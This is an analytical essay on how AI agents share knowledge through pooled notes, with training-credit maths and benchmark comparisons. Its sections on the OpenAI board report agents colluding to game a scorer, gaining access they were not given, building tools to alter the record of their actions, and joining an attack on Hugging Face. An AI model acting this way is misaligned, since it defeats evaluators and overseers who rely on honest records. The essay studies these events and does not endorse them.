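Even if the two versions differed, the board might not be the cause. OpenAI trained this model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and either could make it more likely to look for other agents. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to train one copy with an open channel and another on the same tasks in real isolation, then test both in an empty store. The logs from 8 July offer a clue that is easier to get. If agents first tried to leave files in the old way and turned to folder names when that failed, a habit from training would be the better explanation.

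Outside researchers cannot run these tests because OpenAI stopped using the model on 25 July and moved its weights into restricted storage. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. On present evidence, habit and rediscovery probably worked together, with training making agents more likely to think of the idea and impossible tasks giving thousands of them a reason to do so.

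### When training rewards reading

Whether training could create such a habit depends on how it assigns credit. The rest of this account is reasoning about a common training method, except where it mentions observations by OpenAI or METR. OpenAI has not described its own method in enough detail to check the reasoning directly.

In methods that compare attempts at the same task, each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The method subtracts the group's average reward *r̄*:

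*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*.

If *A*ᵢ is positive, the update makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

Suppose eight agents attempt the same timed question. Two look at a wiki, find a correct answer and pass. The other six do their own research, and only one finishes in time. Three of the eight pass, so with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, the average is 0.375. After subtracting that average, both wiki readers get 0.625, while the six researchers average about −0.21. The update therefore makes looking at the wiki more likely, although nobody decided to reward it and the scorer had no information about where the answers came from.

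Reading does not always pay. Let *q* be the chance that a search turns up a useful note, *p*₀ the chance of passing without one and *p*₁ the chance with one. Let *c* be the loss in the chance of passing that comes from spending time on the search. Training favours looking if

*q*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*.

If one search in ten finds a useful note, and such a note raises the chance of passing from 30 to 90 percent, searching raises the chance of passing by an average of 6 percentage points. Searching is worthwhile as long as the effort it takes away from the task lowers that chance by less than 6 points. The benefit is greatest on tasks an agent rarely solves alone, and it disappears if the agent nearly always solves the task or the notes are usually wrong.

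The reward for looking also depends on the pool being there during training. If the store is empty, looking only wastes time, so further training should gradually weaken the habit. But the July runs were evaluations, which don't change the weights, so an agent that learned to look while the first board existed would have kept looking after the wipe, however little it found.

OpenAI did observe training reward agents for completing tasks in unintended ways. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no function for this. The agent searched its environment, gained access it was not supposed to have, and changed the time. The scorer gave it a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model, as expected from the reasoning above, but its report does not isolate the effect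 of reading notes.

### When training rewards writing

It is harder to see why training would reward an agent for leaving notes. Suppose only one agent in the group of eight would have passed. Its *A*ᵢ would be 1 − 0.125, or 0.875. If it posts the answer first and two others pass by reading it, the average rises to 0.375 and the writer's value falls to 0.625. The note has helped the group, but training now reinforces the writer's actions less strongly. If the readers work on other tasks, the writer loses only the time it spent writing. In both cases, the update gives the writer no credit for the readers' success.

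Training can still encourage an agent to write when the agent benefits. It may use a note to recover what it has dropped from its context window, and OpenAI observed that agents often first wrote into shared systems for this purpose. An agent that posts a request can get a useful answer before its run ends. An agent may also share something to get something back. OpenAI made up an example to illustrate messages it had seen in training: "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?" Here the agent gives one answer and asks for another, possibly in exchange. Agents did something very similar on the German wiki.

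A shared reward would also solve the problem. If a developer scores a team of agents on their joint result, a helpful message raises the sender's reward along with everyone else's. This would fit OpenAI's belief that the habit came from training with its official collaboration tool. Agents may have learned from such training that sharing what they know tends to raise their reward, and then shared in settings where it did not.

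Writing may also spread as a side effect of reading. Agents that visit a board pass more often, and some of them also leave a note there. The training update reinforces every action in a successful attempt, including leaving the note. Over many attempts this effect should mostly cancel out, because visitors that write nothing pass at least as often. The effect could persist if the same weights that make an agent turn to a board also make it post there.

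Finally, a developer may choose between whole models. Copies of a model that leave each other good notes will score better than copies that don't, if they can access those notes. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model also keeps its tendency to write notes, even though no single run was rewarded for writing them. The published accounts don't show that this happened at OpenAI.

METR observed some agents writing for others to their own disadvantage. Among the agents that considered leaving a script to report on the scorer after their run, one called this altruistic, while others weighed it against the risk of failing their own task. At least one set up such a script and then removed it. Learned cooperation would explain the first agent's behavior better than any direct reward for writing. But METR saw these agents only after training, so it could not observe how they came to behave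 this way.

### Cumulative culture

Human knowledge also outlives the people who produce it. *Cultural learning* (Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner, 1993) compared its growth to a ratchet, because people keep their predecessors' improvements and can build on them. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives a minimal definition of this process: somebody changes a behaviour or a product, others learn the change, it improves performance, and these steps repeat to bring further improvements.

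The German wiki meets only part of this definition. An agent found an answer, and others reused it and probably did better on their tasks. But an answer to one question rarely helps anyone find a better answer to another, so the collection mostly became longer. Predicting future questions from pooled ones comes closer to meeting the definition, because it requires many earlier entries. On the OpenAI board, agents gathered information about the scorer shortly before they finished, and later agents used it to plan more precise experiments. Here a later step did depend on an earlier one, although the agents never reached their larger goal of tricking the scorer.

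People can improve on earlier work by examining only the finished products. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2009), Caldwell and Millen had chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes, with newcomers gradually replacing earlier members. Some newcomers could watch others at work, some received explanations, and some saw only finished aeroplanes. The aeroplanes flew further over the generations even in this last group. Agents that find each other's files are in a similar position, and often have written explanations as well.

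An agent whose weights do not change loses what it learned when its run ends, whereas a person who learns from an artifact such as an aeroplane remembers the lesson. The group of agents therefore keeps only what its members write to the pool. If agents learn to read from the pool but not to write to it, the pool stops growing.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied both ways of keeping knowledge in small learning programs. In one, each generation learned from its predecessor within its working memory, without changing its weights. In the other, each new generation trained its weights while it could observe the previous one. Learners improved across generations in both cases, and they outperformed others that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This happened only when training balanced learning from predecessors with independent exploration.

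The second version resembles what OpenAI did by accident from 11 June, when it trained a new model that could access its predecessors' notes. The researchers, however, could compare each generation's improvement with that of learners that had no predecessors. OpenAI has published no such comparison, so it remains unknown how much, if anything, its model inherited through its weights.

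## What counts as a capability gain from a shared pool

Fifty agents that share notes will usually achieve more than one agent working alone. But fifty agents that share nothing will usually achieve more than one as well, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. To find out what the sharing adds, one has to compare the pool with the same number of isolated runs on the same total budget:

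gain = pooled capability − what *n* isolated runs achieve with the same total budget.

If a run can only pass or fail, the isolated runs succeed when at least one of them passes. If runs are scored, the best score counts. The gain from sharing can be negative, since agents spend part of their budget reading from and writing to the pool and may mislead one another.

### Why a single run is the wrong baseline

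Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave copies of the model Qwen3.8-27B twelve hours to work on problems that a program could score. On one machine-learning problem, a single agent scored 52.1 out of 100 on average, the best of ten isolated agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten with a shared forum scored 79.0. Of the team's 26.9-point lead over a single agent, 17 points came from making ten attempts and only about 10 from sharing.

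The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 89 command-line tasks. A single agent solved 52.5 percent of them and a pair that could communicate solved 60.7 percent, an apparent gain of 8 points. But when two agents worked in isolation, at least one succeeded on 62.4 percent, so the communicating pair did slightly worse than the proper baseline. There were only a few trials, and the isolated agents had an advantage because the scorer counted the better of their two results, while the communicating pair submitted only one. Somebody without a reliable scorer would have to guess which of the two results was better.

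A fair comparison between agents with and without a shared pool also requires matching budgets and instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about a third as many per token. However, the independent agents were told to search only each project's core directories, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core directories, both groups seemed to use a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from where the agents were allowed to look, and it is unclear how much came from what they told each other.

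A developer could also use the whole budget on one long run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared single runs with sets of up to ten shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped only once each run had enough to make progress, and newer models often got more out of a single long run. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups with the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also held compute constant and found that collaboration can stop helping as models become more capable. A careful test of a pool therefore includes one long run as a second comparison.

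A pool can beat these baselines because its agents can avoid repeating a discovery, combine partial discoveries, learn from one another's failures, and take risks that are worthwhile only for the group.

### Not repeating a discovery

Suppose a file opens with one of 1,000 possible codes, and fifty agents can each try 20. If they share a record of the codes they have tried, they can try all 1,000 and are certain to open the file. If each agent picks codes at random without sharing, many codes get tried more than once, and the chance that any agent succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Sharing therefore adds 36 percentage points. A developer could get the same benefit without any notes by giving each agent a different list of 20 codes.

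When agents search for a code, a wrong guess reveals nothing about the untried codes, so the agents can gain from each other only by avoiding duplicate work. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this needle search in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*.

Agents often save time by using a shared pool. *Learning to Share* (2026) gave teams working in parallel a shared memory, which cut their average completion time by 8.4 minutes and improved their success rate. On the OpenAI board, PHASEONE[big] saved some work when it learned that its predecessor had already inspected a piece of source code.

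### Combining partial discoveries

Sharing can add much more when a task needs several findings. The Tampere arithmetic task was an extreme case, because neither partner could succeed alone. More often, an agent could make any one of the findings by itself but is unlikely to make all of them in one run.

Suppose a task needs *k* findings, and each run makes each finding with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chances of success are then:

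- one isolated run: *p*^*k*
- at least one of *n* isolated runs: 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*
- a pool of *n* runs that holds all *k* findings: (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*k*

For example, an agent may be able to fix a bug in the invoicing program only if it discovers that the clock is wrong, that one test is out of date and that the tax table loads twice. If each run has a 10 percent chance of making each discovery, one isolated run makes all three 0.1 percent of the time, and at least one of fifty isolated runs does so about 4.9 percent of the time. The chance that all fifty miss a particular discovery is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so if they share what they find, the pool holds all three discoveries about 98.5 percent of the time.

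The pool looks almost a thousand times as good as a single run, but it is about twenty times as good as fifty isolated runs, a gain of 94 percentage points. Matching the pool would take about 4,200 isolated runs.

The gain depends heavily on the task. If *k* is 1, the formulas for the pool and the isolated runs are identical, so sharing adds nothing. If *p* is 0.9, a single run makes all three discoveries 73 percent of the time and fifty isolated runs almost never fail, so sharing can add very little. Similarly, Eichhorn and colleagues found that their message board stopped helping agents that had enough tries to do well alone. If the model can't make one of the discoveries, the pool will never contain it, however many runs there are.

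Findings often have to come in a certain order. Park and colleagues describe this case in terms of time. If *X*ᵢⱼ is the time agent *i* needs for stage *j*, the group finishes after

isolated: minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ  pooled: Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ.

An agent working alone has to complete every stage itself, while agents in a pool can all continue from the furthest point any of them has reached. Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while another needs four and two. Each would take six hours alone, but together they take three. Sharing saves no time if every agent needs the same fixed time for each stage, a case Zheng and colleagues call chain search.

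Park and colleagues also followed a real case, in which three agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible box. One agent noticed that its method left gaps and proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its own version was slow and the score barely changed for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message and made it fast enough to be useful. A third improved it by also counting contact with the walls. The strongest agent working alone had also tried maximising contact, but didn't reach the same quality in three hours. The probability model leaves out most of this work, because in it a finding is already complete and a reader can use it at once.

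### How the gain shrinks

The 98.5 percent figure assumes that runs make discoveries independently, that they write true notes about everything they find, and that a later run reads and recognises what it needs. The table shows the results of changing these assumptions one at a time. Where recognition is imperfect, the result is the chance that one last run succeeds when it relies entirely on the notes. For comparison, fifty isolated runs succeed 4.9 percent of the time.

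| Change to the example | Chance of having all three findings |
|---|---|
| None | 98.5% |
| Runs write down half of what they find | 78.6% |
| Runs write down a fifth of what they find | 25.7% |
| The last run recognises each finding 80% of the time | 50.4% |
| The last run recognises each finding 50% of the time | 12.3% |
| The fifty runs search like 10 independent ones | 27.6% |
| The fifty runs search like 4 independent ones | 4.1% |

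Attempts by copies of one model are probably not independent. When Anthropic had a group of agents build a game, 18 of 30 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. If agents are this similar even in isolation, the similarity worsens the results of both the pool and the baseline of agents that don't communicate. But reading each other's notes can make agents more similar still, and that worsens only the pool's results. In one team that Wang and colleagues studied, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. If sharing makes fifty runs equivalent to only four independent ones, they do worse than fifty that never communicated.

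Agents can fail to recognise important information even when they are talking directly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right, so the groups that chose wrongly usually had enough information between them to choose correctly.

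False notes can be worse than missing ones because a reader who finds a false note may stop looking. If a fifth of the notes are wrong and the last run cannot tell which, its chance of getting three correct notes is again about 50 percent.

Several moderate failures together can eliminate the gain. If the runs find only as much as 10 independent runs would, write down half of it, and leave notes that the last run recognises 80 percent of the time, the last run's chance of success falls to about 3 percent, below the 4.9 percent for fifty isolated runs.

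The model also treats *p* as fixed, although *p* depends on how much each agent can do. Sharing cannot help much if no agent has enough budget to discover anything worth sharing. Park and colleagues gave each of five communicating agents a fifth of the usual budget on two puzzle games, so that the team's total budget equaled that of one ordinary agent. The team did worse than the single agent on both games.

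### Learning from others' failures

A failed attempt is useful to other agents if it rules out other attempts too. Suppose the invoicing program crashes under one of the 81 possible combinations of four settings with three values each. If an agent shows that one value of one setting is not involved in the crash, it rules out 27 combinations, including some that other agents were about to try.

Zheng and colleagues call this factorizable search, because the same component appears in many hypotheses. In a hierarchical search, by contrast, a failure rules out only the more detailed hypotheses that build on the one that failed. In both cases, when there are many wrong hypotheses, their number changes in each round by a factor of roughly

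*r* = *b*(1 − *mq*)^*d*.

Each surviving hypothesis branches into *b* more detailed ones. Each agent runs *m* tests and receives results from *d* other agents, and each result has probability *q* of ruling out a given wrong hypothesis. If *r* is greater than 1, wrong hypotheses multiply faster than agents can eliminate them. With *b* = 2, *m* = 1 and *q* = 0.05, an agent needs results from 14 others to bring *r* below 1.

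In factorizable searches, simple rule-based agents behaved much as the formula predicts. Groups of language models matched it less closely, because agents sometimes didn't share their results or too many pursued the same hypotheses. The benefit therefore depends on agents reporting their failures. Some do this without a manager. In the teams that Wang and colleagues studied, agents began labelling their reports with tags such as WIN and FAIL within the first hour.

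On the OpenAI board, one agent volunteered to test a way of resetting its working environment, despite the risk that it would not recover. It never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and posted warnings not to repeat the test. METR found that the volunteer's transcript ended right after the experiment, and that other agents became much more cautious about forcing resets. Without the board, each agent could have learned of this danger only by losing its own run.

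### Risks that pay off only for the group

METR uses the term "self-risking experiments" for cases like this, in which an agent risks failing its own task to get information for the others. Suppose the agent has a chance *s* of passing if it does not run the experiment, and no chance if it does. The experiment works with probability *e*, and if it works, it raises the chance of passing by *d* for each of *m* other agents. The group can then expect more passes if

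*e* × *m* × *d* > *s*.

Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10 percent chance of working. If success would raise 200 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, the experiment loses the group 0.05 expected passes and gains it 0.2. An isolated agent has no others to help, so *m* is zero and the risk is never worthwhile.

The recruiters on the OpenAI board mostly looked for agents with little budget left, which keeps *s* small. Some experiments put the program an agent had to attack at risk, and without that program the agent would almost certainly fail. Other experiments tested what happened after an agent handed in its work. An agent cannot normally observe this because its run is over by then, but it could arrange for information to reach the board afterwards.

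These experiments often went wrong. Early volunteers set off false alarms and apologised for them. METR found no successes among the agents recruited on 10 July. Early on 11 July, a dozen or more agents offered to help one promising volunteer, and that volunteer's experiment revealed part of how OpenAI ran the scorer.

Agents did not always accept the risk. The agent that first proposed these experiments removed its own script minutes before it finished. It estimated that the script would help in less than 5 percent of cases and endanger its own task in perhaps more than 20 percent. A second agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. A third urged it to keep its word because the result would save "hundreds", and the second agent reasoned that it should go ahead. METR could not confirm that it did.

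### METR's claim about the OpenAI board

METR judges that agents using the board achieved more than even a very long-lived single agent, based on four kinds of achievement. Agents built solvable versions of many impossible tasks, though they never managed to substitute them for the originals. They obtained information about the scorer that became available only after a run had ended. They also developed tools for altering parts of the record of their actions and built shared infrastructure for internet access and for monitoring resets.

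The claim compares about 1,200 agents with one. Even if it is right, it does not show that the agents using the board achieved more than 1,200 isolated agents with the same total budget would have.

For the information about the scorer, the correct baseline is a zero chance of success in isolation, regardless of the number of runs. No experiment is needed to establish this, because an isolated agent cannot receive information that arrives after its run has ended, and no other isolated agent can receive it either.

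The other achievements are harder to judge. Individual agents might have made some of the discoveries without the board. On 9 July, for example, two agents independently gained the same high level of access to the machines that ran their test environments, according to OpenAI. Many isolated runs would probably have produced other such breakthroughs. They would have been much less likely to produce all the pieces of a larger project in a single run, for the same reason that fifty isolated runs rarely include one that makes three unlikely discoveries. But nobody knows the value of *p* for any of these steps, and METR says it would need more experiments or a closer investigation to know how difficult they were.

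Some evidence suggests that a longer run would not have been enough. Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves in two puzzle games. In one game, a team of five with the same total budget finished in 65 percent of trials, while the single agent solved no level in more than about 10 percent of trials. In the other, the team finished in 15 percent of trials, the best of five isolated agents finished in about 8 percent, and the single agent never finished. These games may not be typical, because Park and colleagues chose them on the grounds that communication helped with them. Their agents also ran Sonnet 4.6, while most agents on the OpenAI board ran a model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and that model may make better use of a long run.

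It is also unclear how much the milestones were worth. The agents never found a general way past the scorer in the period METR studied, and they did not need one, because they could already work out flags that would have been enough to pass. The later projects could therefore add little to the number of tasks that agents passed, and some of the volunteers may have given up a pass by not submitting the flag they already knew. The method for working out the flags was also a combined discovery. One agent proposed it, and another, which had obtained the real flag for its own task, confirmed that it gave the right answer.

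Other work on the board was probably wasted too, though METR could not determine how much. One agent predicted a wave of resets from very little data and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the resets did not come when it had predicted. PHASEONE[big] joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because it hoped to reach the programs that agents had to exploit, and it lost interest when the agents it had assigned found no connection. On the other hand, many runs ended suddenly on 12 July, which may have stopped projects that would have succeeded with more time.

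Measuring the gain requires counting the tasks agents pass with the board and without it. METR did not carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, so even the number passed with the board is missing.

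## Experiments with pools built on purpose

Researchers who build a pool themselves can run the same agents on the same tasks with and without it, and count how many more tasks the agents pass with it. They also choose what goes into the pool, who can read it, and what happens to entries that turn out to be useless.

### The life of one entry

Most designed pools follow the same cycle. Software records what an agent did, and a language model distils the record into a lesson or a procedure. The software indexes this entry, a later agent retrieves it, and the system revises, demotes or deletes it based on the results. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoLib, a Microsoft Research system that does all of this automatically, without changing the model's weights or having access to correct answers.

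EvoLib's library holds skills, such as a function from a program, and insights, such as a reminder to scale the data before using a certain statistical method. The following example uses EvoLib's steps with invented numbers.

Suppose the task is to write a program that totals a shop's invoices. The model writes four solutions, each with a few library entries in its context. It also writes its own tests and scores each solution by the share of tests it passes. The scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. EvoLib takes the best solution apart and finds a function that reads dates in several formats, which none of the other solutions contains. The function becomes a new skill with a starting value of

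ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59.

EvoLib then looks for the most similar skill in the library by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It finds an unused function for reading American dates, with a value of 0.19. The model judges that the two do the same job and merges them into one more general function, whose value is the average of their two values, 0.39.

A later task is to sort hotel bookings by arrival date. EvoLib narrows the library to entries that resemble the task and draws from them at random, favouring those with a higher weight. Two of the four new solutions receive the date function and score 0.6 on average, while the other two average 0.5. EvoLib records ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18 as the function's benefit to a later task and raises its weight to 0.39 + 0.18 = 0.57. On a third task, solutions with the function average 0.4 and those without it 0.5, so EvoLib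 records a benefit of ln(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.22. The average benefit drops to −0.02 and the weight to 0.39 − 0.02 = 0.37, so later solutions will receive the function less often, though EvoLib never deletes it.

An insight has no starting value, so its weight depends entirely on how well later solutions do. So unlike training that rewards each run separately, EvoLib credits a useful note when later runs that read it succeed, and the note can become more prominent long after the run that produced it ends.

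Other pools lack parts of the cycle. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a skill library for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The library revises skills as new evidence arrives, but it has no automatic way to merge them or undo a bad revision.

### Why Agent KB's headline gain shrank

*AGENT KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) filled a store in advance, using about 7,500 tasks from four other collections, whereas EvoLib learns from the tasks it is working on. The store was then tested on GAIA, 165 questions that require research, reasoning and tool use. A language model wrote the entries from logs of successful and failed runs, following examples annotated by people. Each entry describes a type of problem, the steps of a solution and sometimes the ways it can fail.

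Agents search the store twice. Before the first attempt, a "student" agent looks for general strategies and turns them into a plan for the agent that does the work. Afterwards, a "teacher" agent summarises the log, identifies steps that are likely to contain errors and searches for entries about them. The teacher doesn't know whether the answer was right. The working agent then uses the teacher's advice in a second attempt.

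In one example, an agent had to measure the distance between two atoms listed in a protein file. Without the store, it used the first lines that looked like atom entries, which belonged to the surrounding solvent, and answered 0.961 ångströms. With advice from the store to use only the protein's own atoms and compare the result with known bond lengths, it correctly answered 1.456 ångströms.

The paper's first version advertised an overall gain of up to 16.28 percentage points on GAIA, while the fifth version gives 6.06 points when an agent gets one try. The smaller gain was already in the first version's results for the model GPT-4.1:

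| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No store | 55.15% |
| Agent KB | 61.21% |
| Agent KB, counting the better of the original and revised answers | 67.27% |
| The same, with voting, improved retrieval and format corrections | 73.94% |

The larger gains come from comparing an agent that had the store and several attempts with one that had no store and a single attempt. When the fifth version also gave the agent without the store two or three attempts, Agent KB's advantage was about 2.4 to 6.7 points. The figure of 16.28 also does not match the overall gains in the first version's table, which are 18.79 points for GPT-4.1 and 16.36 for Claude 3.7. A gain of 16.28 points is what 14 more correct answers among the 86 medium-difficulty questions would give.

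Only part of the 6.06-point gain comes from the store, because Agent KB's agents also worked through each question twice and had two helpers. When Tang and colleagues turned off retrieval but kept the rest, the score was 57.58 percent, so retrieval added 3.6 points, or six questions. The full gain of ten questions is the net result of 25 errors that disappeared and 15 new ones. If the store made no difference and answers varied between runs, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 15 percent of the time.

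The results on SWE-bench Lite, in which agents fix bugs in real software, are clearer for some models. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 3.7 solved 30 percent of the tasks without the store and 46.67 percent with it. With 100 steps, the figures were 41.33 and 48.33 percent. The store may have helped more with 50 steps because it reduced the number the agent needed for exploring. GPT-4.1 gained only 4 percentage points with 50 steps and 3 with 100.

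*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports a larger effect from a similar design. A GPT-4.1 agent received guidelines distilled from runs on one part of AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks, and then attempted tasks from another part. On the hardest tasks, it completed 47.6 percent of scenarios with the guidelines and 19.1 percent without them. The agent was otherwise the same, so the guidelines probably caused the difference.

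Neither comparison counts the computing used to fill the pool. Agent KB drew on roughly 45 earlier tasks for every GAIA question, and the same computing could have gone toward many more attempts at the questions themselves. But the pool only has to be filled once, so this computing matters less the more often agents use the pool. An equal-budget comparison for this kind of pool therefore depends on how many later tasks use it.

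### A library against repeated attempts

Xu and colleagues compared EvoLib with isolated attempts that used the same number of tokens, counting each output token as four input tokens. In the isolated condition, the model attempted each problem several times and submitted the solution it rated highest. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Best of several isolated attempts | EvoLib |
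|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-MIT maths competition | o4-mini | 57.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| BigCodeBench Hard | GPT-4o | 29.7 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| LiveCodeBench Hard | o4-mini | 58.8 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

EvoLib gained 11 to 20 points over a single attempt, but only 2.5 to 3.6 over isolated attempts with the same budget. On LiveCodeBench, EvoLib scored 70.0, the same as a method that repeatedly combines solutions to the same problem and carries nothing over to other problems.

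EvoLib went through each set of problems several times, so some of its gain could have come from earlier attempts at the same problem. To check this, Xu and colleagues gave every BigCodeBench problem its own library. These separate libraries did worse than the shared one, especially with larger budgets. This is good evidence that entries from one problem helped with others. The shared library did worse when the researchers stopped merging similar entries or gave all entries the same weight.

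A pool that grades its own entries is limited by the accuracy of its grading. On BigCodeBench, the model's own tests were fairly weak at identifying working solutions, scoring 67.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. EvoLib still outperformed isolated attempts, perhaps because it averages an entry's results over many tasks. When a weaker model wrote the tests, EvoLib's lead was only 1.6 points, with 35.4 percent solved versus 33.8 percent. Xu and colleagues expect the method to work best where checking a solution is easier than producing one.

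Microsoft's *EvoLib* tests its library on planning tasks that arrive one at a time, with a single attempt at each. With the library, the model completed 72.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.8 percent without it and 65.0 percent for Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting one set of notes. EvoLib's lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet was largest, at 9 points, when different types of task came in random order. The paper suggests that this advantage would be useful in practice, since an assistant cannot choose the order of its users' requests.

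### Folders that agents share while they work

Agents can also use a pool while they are all working on the same problem. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system for problems where a program can score a solution but nobody knows the best one. Each agent has its own workspace, with a link to three shared folders. *Attempts* holds every solution with its score, *notes* holds observations, and *skills* holds scripts and procedures that agents can reuse. The system reminds agents to write notes as they work, to organise the notes after a certain number of attempts, and to reconsider their approach when they stop making progress.

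Knowledge Space's guide to this design, *Shared Knowledge Layers for Multi-Agent Systems*, states that the shared folders bring "3-10x higher improvement rates" and require four times fewer evaluations. The improvement rate is the share of evaluated solutions that beat the best score so far. Qu and colleagues report a rate 3 to 10 times higher, but they were comparing a single CORAL agent with older search programs, in which fixed rules decide which earlier solutions the model sees. No agents shared information in that comparison. CORAL's rate was between 1.3 and 6.3 times that of the older program with the highest rate on each task.

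In CORAL's paper, Qu and colleagues compared four agents that shared folders with a single agent on 13 tasks. On every task, the four agents needed more evaluations to reach their final score than the single agent needed to reach its own. One task was to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The program started at 147,734 cycles, and the previous record was 1,363. The single agent reached 1,350 after 56 evaluations, 43 percent of which improved on the best score. The four agents reached 1,103 after 596 evaluations, 9 percent of which were improvements. They found a faster program but did not search more efficiently.

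To separate the effect of sharing from that of extra agents, Qu and colleagues compared four sharing agents with the best of four isolated ones on three tasks, and the sharing agents did better on all three. The sharing agents may have used more evaluations, though. If each isolated agent used 56 evaluations on the cycle task, the four would have used 224 in total, well below the sharing agents' 596. However, agents on that task ran until they stopped improving, so the isolated ones could have continued if they had still been making progress.

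Agents also built on each other's work. On the cycle task, 36 percent of attempts started from another agent's code. These attempts set a new best score 17 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of all new best scores. Part of the difference is probably due to agents choosing promising code to start from. In another test, Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills, and its result worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601, but this measures only the value of an agent's own notes and skills.

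### How many isolated agents match a team

Park and colleagues used a similar arrangement, with a shared directory and a common log. They told the agents about each other and asked each to announce a different approach, support its claims with measurements, and switch to another agent's approach only if the results were clearly better. An agent that switched had to keep at least one difference of its own. These instructions may account for part of the teams' advantage.

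The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra now solves these games easily, so Park and colleagues used the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 to leave room for improvement. They counted a game as solved if any agent completed it.

| Agents | Isolated | Sharing | Isolated agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
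| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Every agent had the same limit on moves in the game, but the teams produced nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of isolated agents. The extra tokens alone don't explain the teams' higher success rates, because isolated agents needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to reach the same rates.

The average team member also did better than the average isolated agent. The benchmark has a second score that compares the number of moves an agent makes with the number people need. On this score, isolated agents averaged 3.8 percent and members of five-agent teams averaged 8.9 percent, about the same as the best of five isolated agents. A team's success therefore does not come only from having more chances for one agent to do well.

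Teams also did better on problems where a solution can keep improving. On a task of packing irregular pieces into a box, the best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5 percent of the space, while the best of 60 isolated agents filled 88.3 percent. The two groups had the same total working time. Four CORAL agents that could search the web held the previous record of 89.4 percent. Park and colleagues report only the best run of each kind, which is reasonable for a search for records but gives little evidence of how a typical team performs.

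In their longest experiment, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. After 96 hours, the team had written a 1,957-byte program, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four isolated agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. Early on, one agent designed a network that used the same small layer nine times instead of storing nine different ones. The other three adopted it within ten minutes and began shrinking different parts.

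Later, that agent's version had fallen behind, at 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. The agent combined its version with another agent's more compact final layer and reached 1,959 bytes. The other agent then saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the stored values. An isolated agent would have had to come up with both improvements itself.

### Devices left behind and text that decays

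Park and colleagues kept a team's whole pool while the team was working but passed none of it on to the next team. Other researchers study how a pool changes over many generations. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which identical agents with no assigned roles build devices in a simulated world. The devices stay there, and later agents copy and refine them. Measuring how much the devices contribute would require a comparison with a second society of the same size whose devices disappear when their makers do.

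Agents need more than objects left in a world to make cumulative progress. *TerraLingua* (2026) studies a similar simulated society. Its agents reused what others had made, wrote down norms and built institutions, but only when the population survived, agents did not have too much to process, and old artifacts stayed within reach. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work.

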